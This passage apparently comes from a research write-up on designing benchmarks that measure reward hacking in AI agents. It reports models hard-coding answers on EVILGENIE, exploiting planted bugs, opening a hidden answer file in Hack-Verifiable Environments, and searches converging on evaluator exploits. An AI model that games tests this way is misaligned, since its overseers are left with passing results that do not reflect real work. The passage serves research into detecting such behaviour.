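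The task must also have an honest solution that the search could realistically find. On EVILGENIE's nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers, Codex hard-coded answers 44% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the other problems. Codex still solved two of the nine honestly, but some of them are nearly impossible to pass without an exploit. Using tasks that hard is an easy way to raise the exploit rate, but it leaves little chance that the search will find a genuine improvement before it finds an exploit.

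Results from one loophole may not carry over to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, GPT-5.4 exploited planted bugs in 28% of trials but never opened a hidden answer file. Grok 4.1 Fast exploited the bugs about as often (32%) but opened the file in 56% of trials. The surrounding system may matter too. Before building BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents in an existing research pipeline with strict instructions and found no cheating, even after they added pressure and set unattainable targets.

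Researchers could avoid some of these problems by reusing evaluators whose natural flaws were discovered later. For example, they could run the search with the original PRISM evaluator and privately label the programs with a corrected copy. The KV-cache evaluator is another candidate because two of its first four runs ended on the exploit, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. These flaws are known because earlier searches found them, so this approach would still favour exploits that are easy to find with detailed scores.
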